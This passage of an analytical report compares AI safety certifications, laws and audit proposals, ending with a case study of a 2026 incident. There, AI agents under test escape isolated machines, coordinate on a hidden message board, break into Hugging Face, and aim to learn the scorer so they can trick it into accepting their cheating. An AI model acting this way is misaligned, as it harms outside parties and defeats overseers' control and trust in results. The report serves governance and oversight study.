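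According to Ziosi and colleagues, safety engineers usually prefer to make a product inherently safe, then to add guards, and only then to rely on instructions. For the biologist's model, that might mean removing dangerous material from the training data, then blocking dangerous requests, and only then publishing a policy against making weapons. Clause 6.1.3 doesn't rank measures this way, so the developer could choose the policy.

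The ranking matters because many safeguards on AI models are weak. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Developers can train a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but attackers can often bring it back. Filtering the training data is difficult and expensive, though early evidence suggests that it can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects. Filtering has to happen before training, and the biologist raised the suspicion after at least some of the training was done.

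Clause 8.3 is more demanding because it requires the developer to carry out its treatment plan, verify that it works, and revise it if it doesn't. An auditor could ask who tried to get around the blocks and how often they succeeded. Without that evidence, the developer would have trouble showing that it met the clause.

The statement of applicability can hide a mistake in the risk assessment, because a developer may justify leaving out a control on the ground that the assessment found it unnecessary. If the developer scored the weapon risk too low, at 5 out of 25, it could use that score to justify leaving out almost every control against that risk. The Nimrod's engineers made a similar mistake when they listed the fire hazard but judged it unlikely.

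Control A.6.2.5 comes closest to blocking a release. It requires the organisation to have a deployment plan and to "ensure that appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". If the developer had written a rule that no model may give novices substantial help with biological weapons, releasing this model would break that rule. But the developer decides which requirements are appropriate and can change them through its own procedures. If a system fails the documented criteria, the guidance says that the organisation should reconsider or manage the deficiencies, but not that it should withhold the system.

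### Internal audit and management review

Clause 9.2 requires internal audits to check whether the developer meets the standard and its own requirements, and whether the management system works in practice. The developer must choose auditors who can be objective and should give more attention to important processes. An internal auditor could discover that nobody had followed up the biologist's report, or that the team had skipped a test to meet a launch date. But if the auditor samples five of 40 risk assessments at random, they have an 87.5% chance of missing the biological one.

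Top management must also review the system at planned intervals. Clause 9.3.2 lists what the review has to include, such as audit results, monitoring results and changes in the company's circumstances. The list omits the results of risk assessments, which ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard, includes in its equivalent list. Unlike the security standard, the AI standard therefore does not require executives to look at the main risks.

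The designated managers who accepted the risk need not be top managers. The head of the product could sign off, even if their bonus depended on releasing the model on time. The standard doesn't require the developer to send such a decision to its board. A careful developer would do so anyway, and the certifier would then check that the board had received it.

### The certifier's two visits

The outside audit has two stages. In stage 1, under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors mainly review documents and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the system works as described. The company must correct any major nonconformity they find before it can get the certificate. Certifiers then return at least once a year and repeat the full assessment every three years.

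AIQI Consortium says that a new organisation may be able to get ISO/IEC 42001 certification before it is fully operational, if it can show that suitable policies and procedures are in place. The certificate may therefore cover a process for handling dangerous capabilities that the company has never used.

Suppose several developers have models that give novices the same dangerous help. One developer requires biologists to assess every model before release but skips the assessment. The auditor compares the rule with the records and finds a nonconformity. Another developer gives its model a test that is too easy, finds nothing alarming and records the risk as low. This developer will probably pass the audit unless somebody on the audit team understands why the test was too easy.

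The third developer runs excellent tests and finds the danger. A designated manager accepts the risk in writing because a competitor is about to release a similar model. If the developer's own criteria allow that decision and no law forbids it, this developer could also pass the audit. The auditor may object, but would have trouble naming a clause that the developer had broken.

Even in the first case, the certifier could only withhold, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Clause 10.2 would require the developer to control the problem and deal with its consequences. That might well mean delaying the model, but the developer would make that decision. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits companies from using a management-system mark in a way that suggests the product itself is certified.

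### What the record is worth

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that it requires developers to consider harm to people and societies, including harm from foreseeable misuse, while many risk processes deal mainly with losses to the company. The same clauses would not need revision to cover a danger that nobody had thought of when the standard was published in 2023.

The process also creates a record and makes someone responsible for the decision. Once the developer has identified the biological risk, it must keep the assessment, the treatment plan and the approval. A manager who has to sign the approval may ask more questions than one who can let a release go ahead without signing anything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites experimental evidence from 1996 that people check more carefully, and defer less to automated systems, when they feel accountable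 for a decision. After an accident, investigators could also use the record to see who knew about the risk and what they decided.

Early adopters seem to value this discipline. In an account of businesses' experiences, AI Standards Hub calls the formal structure for managing risk encouraging, but reports that companies find it hard to identify the risks, largely because AI changes so quickly. The structure helps most once somebody has noticed the danger, as the biologist did.

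Analysts who compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU's AI Act repeatedly note that the standard covers management systems and is not a technical specification for individual AI systems. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) make this point in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. To assess software that reads emotions from faces, they instead used a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which required them to examine the system itself. They found that the data lacked the information on race and age needed to check for fairness, and technical tests then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance.

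*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) separates checks on an organisation's processes from tests of how a system behaves. It cites ISO/IEC 42001 for a check that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight of AI, but uses other sources for the stress tests and simulated attacks that assess technical robustness and safety. It treats the two kinds of check as complementary. That seems right, because a developer needs good tests to get useful results and a process to make it less likely to ignore them.

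The record is useful, but it makes the model safer only if someone acts on it. BP had written warnings before the Texas City explosion. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have confirmed that such warnings existed and that someone was responsible for them. The auditor could also have objected if BP had failed to carry out its own plan, but could not have overruled a plan that accepted too much risk.

### Where ordinary risk management does not yet fit

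A developer that wanted to do all this well would still run into problems that nobody has solved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which Ziosi and colleagues published in April 2026, sorts the difficulties at each stage of risk management into three kinds: disagreement among scientists, established methods that do not suit frontier AI, and companies' failure to do what experts already agree on.

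Estimating the risk is a problem of the second kind. Safety engineers combine the severity of an outcome with its likelihood. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, asking whether a model can give dangerous help. They often leave out how many people would try to use that help and what other obstacles they would face.

Some researchers are trying to fill this gap by breaking an attack into steps. Suppose a novice has to complete five steps and has a 10% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. If a model raises the chance to 30% at three of the steps, the overall chance rises to 27 in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be very uncertain. Researchers have already applied a similar method to nine kinds of cyberattack, for which there is much more evidence.

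The choice of baseline is also a problem, because developers increasingly measure a new model's extra risk against something that already exists, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If each model raises the risk by 10% over the last one, the developer can call every increase small, but after eight releases the risk will have more than doubled. At the current pace of major releases, that would take about two years and five months, less than the life of a single ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

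Ziosi and colleagues also find no settled way to combine different risks into one decision. A model might be excellent at detecting disease outbreaks but also help someone cause one. Older methods sometimes let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another, but it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a model. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves this to the developer's own criteria too.

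The developer's decision about whether the model is safe to deploy may also come too late, because the biologist's colleagues might already be using it every day. Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how companies approve internal use of their most advanced models. Clause 6.1.4 does cover the consequences of developing a system, but the main control on release, A.6.2.5, refers only to deployment. An auditor should ask whether the developer counts internal use as deployment.

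Better certification would not settle most of these questions, because an auditor can't hold a company to a method that doesn't exist yet. The auditor can still ask how the company dealt with the uncertainty, for example whether it left a safety margin for attackers more skilled than its testers.

### The European draft

The EU's draft standard for quality management, prEN 18286, would remove some of the developer's freedom. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote it to support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality-management system. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives, whereas the European draft starts from the law's requirements for the product, which are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider could not satisfy the draft just by following a process designed around its own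 goals.

CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for public comment in October 2025. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act, but only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Autischer and colleagues describe the wider set of harmonised standards as delayed and incomplete. Europe has separately adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which the Slovenian Institute for Standardization's *Information technology* (2026) lists as a 2026 European standard, but adoption alone does not give companies the legal presumption.

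Even when finished, prEN 18286 would not be the main rule for the biologist's model, because Article 17 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or reads emotions. The AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models in a different chapter, and the EU has a separate code of practice for the companies that build them.

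## Rules and audits written for catastrophic AI risk

Under ISO/IEC 42001, somebody at the developer has to argue that a biological weapon belongs in the risk assessment. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it belongs there from the start. The code's safety and security chapter is one of five instruments that deal directly with severe AI failures. The others are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the frontier safety frameworks that developers write for themselves, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

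| Instrument | Does it specify the hazard? | Can its method detect the hazard? | Is the auditor competent and independent? | Does a bad finding stop anything? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Yes: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus a duty to look for others | Probably, if the developer tests to the required standard | Qualified outsiders test the model, with exceptions | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable by its own criteria | Voluntary, but helps companies meet binding duties |
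| SB 53 (California) | Yes: CBRN weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, and loss of control | The developer chooses the method | No audit required | No, but breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, much as in California | The developer chooses the method | No audit required, but a state office has oversight | No, but the state can seek fines | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
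| Frontier safety frameworks | Usually CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour | Often, through tests for dangerous capabilities | Mostly the developer's staff, with some invited outsiders | Only if the developer keeps its promise | Voluntary, except where a law requires them |
| White House accord | Yes: cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems unprompted | The developer chooses the method | Outside auditor, with no definition of "qualified" or "independent" | Companies should fix problems, but need not halt a release | Voluntary, with the first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

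### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe, large-scale risks. A company that signs the EU's code of practice can use it to show that it meets these duties. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this another way. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

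If a signatory's biologist suspected that a model could help novices build a weapon, the company would have to test for that ability and try as hard to draw it out as a determined attacker would. If the risk was unacceptable, the company would have to reduce it before going any further with the model, including using it internally. This is much stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a manager accept the risk in writing. But the developer still decides what counts as acceptable. It sends a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, whose staff have to judge whether the tests were adequate.

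Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer looks for an evaluator and cannot find one. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a proper search. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception reflects a real shortage of specialists, but it lets that shortage remove the outside check. A stricter rule would delay some safe models, though it would also give developers a reason to help train evaluators.

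The code would be hard to turn into a checklist, because it requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it names and to keep up with the best available tests. The code is less strict about internal checks. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage these risks, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but can choose who does the work.

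Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model that broke out of a test environment and hurt nobody might not count. The code is broader in places, for example in giving signatories five days to report the theft of a model.

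### Two state laws without an audit

California's SB 53 works mainly through publication. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

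A developer that promised to test for biological weapons and didn't could face a fine, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises few and vague. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and that companies generally just need to have some kind of safety policy.

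SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold exempts small companies, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and kept its model private, however dangerous the model was.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It was signed on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two state laws only partly cover deliberate misuse of AI systems and unintended behaviour by them, while the EU code fully covers both.

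Neither state requires an outside audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois does require an audit. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column for accountants, Bramwell (2026) writes that the Illinois statute describes a profession that does not exist. Demand may eventually create auditors, but in the meantime developers will hire whoever is available.

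Without these laws, a frontier safety framework is only a promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable commercially, but it means the least careful developer can lead others to weaken their safeguards.

### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Suppose a model in training tries to break into a computer outside its test environment. The first layer is the developer's own controls, which should detect and stop the attempt. Second, an internal team checks whether those controls are working and whether somebody has fixed the problem. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again. Fourth, an independent board committee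 receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This structure is sensible and would have helped at BP's Texas City refinery, where nobody with enough authority acted on the auditors' warnings. But the accord is two pages long and creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". However, the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

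The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) will each form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

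The companies therefore have four weeks to hire their auditors, and the standards are not due until a month after that. Auditors need requirements to audit against, so the first ones hired may have little to do in January, or may help write the standards they will later apply. No deadline applies to the audits themselves, as Stan points out, so a company could keep all five promises without anyone having tested a model.

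### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Some of the clearest criticism of the accord comes from audit firms that could profit from it. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN also calls for rules for auditors.

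Both firms have an obvious interest in strict rules on qualifications, which would probably favour established firms over new ones. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and issued OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The interest is explicit in the summary of Sullivan's article, which argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being "undercut by those who don't" do the work properly.

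The objection is still a good one. The Gujarat experiment found that auditors misreported far less after researchers changed who chose and paid them, and the accord lets the developer choose and pay its own auditor. But the accreditation these firms already hold would not solve the problem by itself. A firm can be excellent at checking whether a control exists and still employ nobody who can judge a biological test. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills, and that neither group can automatically assess everything.

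The companies could at least have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, such as disclosure of financial ties and adequate access to the model. AEF-1 includes a checklist, which suits this purpose because questions such as whether an evaluator owns shares in the developer have clear answers. However, AEF-1 does not require that evaluators have access to the people who built the model or to the development process.

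### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it and provides insurance for agents. In 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering that pairs the certification with a SOC 2 examination. Testers repeat their tests every quarter because the risks change.

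Suppose Mango, the company that sells software to accountants, added an agent that answered clients' questions about their tax returns. The SOC 2 auditor would check who could reach the database, but might never try to persuade the agent to reveal another client's return, as the AIUC-1 testers would.

AIUC-1 has requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most of them concern everyday failures, including leaked data, invented answers, offensive language and unauthorised actions. The society category also covers catastrophic hazards, requiring guardrails against cyberattacks and against help with CBRN weapons, but a company can satisfy these requirements by documenting existing guardrails.

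Even a thorough test of Mango's agent would reveal little about the underlying model. The agent might refuse to discuss anything except tax while the same model answers a biologist's questions in another product. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

Quarterly testing improves on an annual audit. At the current pace of major releases, testers would usually examine an agent at least once before its developer moved it to the next model. Updating the tests each quarter would also make them harder for companies to prepare for. There would probably be enough testers, since trying to trick a customer service agent takes less specialised knowledge than assessing whether a model can help someone with a pathogen.

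AIUC has more incentive to be careful than most certifiers, because it may have to pay claims if the agents it insures fail. This should work for common, moderately expensive failures. The incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurance policy has a limit and the damage could be thousands of times greater than that limit.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a frontier developer could involve three weeks of access to a chatbot or years of access to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers can tell which kind of audit they are looking at.

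| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Problems in systems they did not sample, and secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
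| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, and any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Both dates in the table assume that large investments begin soon. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor has to assume the company is cheating, for example if the United States and China agreed on safety rules and each wanted proof that the other was following them.

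AAL-1, the level that auditors could already reach, is the least useful against catastrophe. An AAL-1 audit can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but a skilled attacker may be able to draw out one that those tests miss. Customers could easily take "no evidence of dangerous capabilities" to mean much more than it does. Publishing the audit's level with its result should help, if customers know what the level means.

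Higher levels are also meant to prevent what the researchers call abstraction errors, in which auditors draw a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. They might approve the public chatbot while staff use a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions. They might test a safety filter that the developer loosens a week later, or find that customers' accounts are secure even though the model itself is easy to steal. According to the researchers, at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

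### Keeping the audit from becoming a form

Brundage and colleagues see two ways their audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Companies may learn to satisfy a measure without becoming safer, and standards may take years to update while AI changes in months. They would therefore keep the goals fixed and let auditors change the methods.

Several proposed safeguards would make an audit harder to game. Auditors would write down their questions and criteria before seeing any results, so that nobody could change the criteria afterwards to produce a pass. They would keep their tests private and plant distinctive text in them, so they could later check whether the developer had trained a model on the tests. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw a negative conclusion.

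A non-profit body would audit the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, compare the results and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat and would probably catch laziness and dishonesty. It would be worse at catching ignorance, because two teams with the same training may miss the same danger.

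Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The researchers very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even at $600,000 each, auditing every major release at AAL-1 would cost a developer about $2 million a year.

Finding auditors will be harder. Many experts hold shares in the companies they would audit. Financial regulators also often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the White House accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds. Taking on other work would lower that share but leave its specialists less time for frontier models.

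Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting academics, letting large audit firms subcontract to small research groups, and creating an accreditation scheme with separate credentials for subjects such as biosecurity. They also propose protecting good-faith auditors from lawsuits, since a small firm might otherwise refuse the riskiest clients. These steps would help, but training a specialist takes years. The researchers also have an interest in the outcome, since several work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and two work for AIUC.

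The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses the conflict of interest more directly by proposing a body that would both accredit evaluators and provide funding. If it also assigned evaluators to companies, the arrangement would be close to the one that worked in Gujarat. According to the article, AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This is a slight exaggeration, because government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models, but it is a fair description of the private market.

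### Reviews of compliance and of understanding

A less ambitious idea is to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Gomez and colleagues report little evidence that outsiders currently do this. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers who could do the review, what they could see, how they would judge compliance, how much they would publish, when they would do it and what the company should do with the findings. For each question, it offers a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

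They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure staff and outsiders. They also see drawbacks, including the risk of leaks and damage to a company's reputation, but think the company could partly manage these by borrowing practices from other industries.

Compliance reviews need fewer scarce specialists than the other proposals do. An experienced auditor who knows no biology can find out whether a company ran a promised test before release and whether the right executive saw the result. The findings could also help California enforce SB 53, which is difficult if nobody outside a company knows that it has broken its framework.

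But this is also the proposal most likely to become a checklist, because the framework already lists what to check. A reviewer can catch a developer that ignores its own rules but will pass one that carefully follows weak rules. A more ambitious review could also give an opinion on whether the framework is adequate, but the reviewer would then need the specialists again.

As AI systems write more of a developer's code, staff may approve work they do not understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that an independent auditor pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, which would be much harder to rehearse. If they couldn't explain it, they would have to stop that work, and any release that depended on it, until they could.

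In an invented example, a team gives an auditor a good explanation of how its software picks the best version of a model. The auditor then asks what happens to a test run that stops early. The team leader says the software excludes it, but the code fills in the missing scores with typical ones, so an unfinished run could be picked as the best. The team's routine checks had shown no problem. A fixed questionnaire would probably have missed the mistake too, because finding it took a follow-up question.

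Failing these audits has a real consequence, but they need auditors who can read advanced research code, and those people are scarce too. The audits also test whether the staff understand the work, not whether the model is dangerous, so a team that can explain a dangerous model could pass.

### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments should license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Legislators would set the outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve it. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

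The proposal involves much more than hiring an auditor. In an earlier version of the article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government could authorise a private regulator to impose requirements on its clients and collect fines from them. A company could choose its regulator but had to have one.

The usual objection to letting companies choose between private regulators is that they will pick the most lenient one. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) responds to this objection. To get and keep a licence, a regulator would have to show that its approach achieved the outcome the government had set. Competing regulators could then offer a cheaper or faster method, but not a less safe one.

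That answer works well for harms that people can count. If the target were a maximum number of data leaks, the government could soon see which regulator's clients had too many. But the answer works badly for catastrophes. Suppose the government allowed each company a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year. By the 3/n rule, a regulator with six clients would need 5,000 years without a catastrophe to show that it had met the target.

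In practice the government would have to judge the regulators in some other way. If it checked whether they followed approved procedures, it would be using a checklist again, this time for the regulators. Testing them on models with planted dangerous behaviour would be better, but would cover only dangers that somebody had already imagined.

Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the fear of a "race to the bottom" and the limits of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Freedman works for Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* presents the California bill SB 813 as a version of this idea that could start a "race to the top". The bill would give companies some protection from lawsuits if a private certifier approved them. This protection would certainly attract customers to certifiers, but it would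 also make a lenient certifier more valuable, because a company could buy legal protection without doing much to earn it.

Licensing could also make the shortage of auditors worse at first. The system needs several regulators competing for the same companies' business, and each would need its own experts in biology, cybersecurity and AI. Over time, steady income from customers who are required to buy their services should draw more people into the field. Private firms can also pay more than most governments, which helps when competing with AI companies for staff.

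The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American proposals for outside assessment, including state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans. It stresses the difficulty of building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

That difficulty is a good reason not to require licences yet. An agency that had to choose good evaluators today might license large firms with impressive procedures and shut out small research groups that are better at finding dangers. But without licences, nothing would stop a developer from choosing the least demanding evaluator. The same organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people. A government could reduce both problems by opening temporary licences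 to small groups as well as large firms, and renewing them only for evaluators that kept finding dangers others had missed.

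## Certificates and incidents at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as well as the usual security certificates. In 2026, both disclosed that their models had acted on other organisations' computers without permission. These incidents can show whether the failures happened in parts of the company that auditors had examined, but not how often certified developers fail. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and there is no clear group of uncertified developers to compare the certified ones with.

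### What the certificates cover

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification on 13 January 2025, according to Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs. Anthropic also lists ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports on a help page about its commercial products. The page gives no dates, scopes or certifying bodies, and customers have to request the documents.

Schellman issued OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its date is unconfirmed, but Stackposture, a site that tracks vendors' certifications, had recorded the certificate by 10 June 2026.

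| Certificate or report | Stated scope | Research, training and internal testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SOC 2 Type II | Business versions of ChatGPT, and the API through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models | Not listed |
| OpenAI, ISO/IEC 27001 | The API and business versions of ChatGPT | Not listed |
| OpenAI, ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business products and models | Includes model development; unconfirmed for prototypes and test systems |
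| Anthropic, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 | Listed for commercial products | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic, ISO/IEC 42001 | Includes model development | Unconfirmed for test systems |

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows what its security audits cover, and everything in it is a product that customers can buy. That is reasonable, since a hospital that sends patient records to ChatGPT mainly wants to know whether ChatGPT will protect them. The AI certificate is broader, and OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes it as covering "products and models" in the company's role as an "AI producer", ISO's term for an organisation that designs, develops and tests AI systems. It is unclear whether that includes prototypes OpenAI never meant to sell, or the computers it tests prototypes on.

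The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to collect a developer's SOC 2 and ISO reports and check whether they cover the places where the developer trains its models.

Less evidence is available about other developers. According to State of AI, a secondary source, every major AI vendor has a SOC 2 Type II report. It names the cloud services of Google and Microsoft but not Meta or xAI, so Meta's and xAI's certificates remain unconfirmed.

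OpenAI has also made its SOC 2 audits less frequent. Each report used to cover six months, but the latest one in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* covers the twelve months to 30 June 2026, so customers wait longer for each new report. OpenAI says the change follows industry practice and gives customers a more comprehensive assessment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. To measure the models' full ability, staff had turned off some of the usual safeguards and relied on isolated computers with no direct internet access. The models could still reach an internal store of software packages, and they used flaws in it to get onto the internet, where they found login details that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical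 report, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR (2026), working with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents had already found a way to cheat on the hacking problems. In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting the cheating.

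OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders did not recognise how important this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
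| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package store | Took the store offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A tool detected agents misusing OpenAI's own systems | Connected its agents to the break-in and stopped the ExploitGym tests |

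Hugging Face therefore noticed the break-in first. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week later, which was nearly eight weeks after an OpenAI team had first seen agents break the rules. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems set off the alert that led to the discovery. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation and might have made the connection.

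### Whether a wider audit would have helped

The first two warnings came within the SOC 2 period, which ended on 30 June. The SOC 2 report could still have been entirely accurate, because the research environment was not on the list of audited products and the incident did not affect customers' data.

If the audit had included the research environment, an ordinary security auditor might have objected that many separate tests used the same login for the package store. That finding would have been useful, but probably not enough to keep the agents from getting out. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work on 5 and 6 July, and agents found another way out on 8 July. They exploited flaws that the software's maker did not know about, so no checklist could have included those flaws.

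An auditor would have found it even harder to criticise the handling of the 27 June alert. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders investigated promptly and found the right cause. Somebody then decided whether to stop the test. An auditor could have confirmed all of this without asking whether the decision was sensible. Answering that question requires some understanding of what a large group of capable agents might do next.

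A management-system audit could have helped more with escalation. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control for reporting concerns, and the concerns of the team that saw the message board in May should have reached senior people. OpenAI has since begun to define which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. An auditor doesn't need to know about hacking to check that such rules exist and that staff follow them. If the certificate covered the research environment, the certifier should have looked for these rules before July.

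The incident does not seem to have affected the certificates. OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat does not mention them. As of late November, the trust portal carried no notice that a certifier had suspended or amended a certificate. The ISO/IEC 42001 scope description was the same in October as in June. A certifier may have reviewed the case privately, as certifiers rarely publish such reviews.

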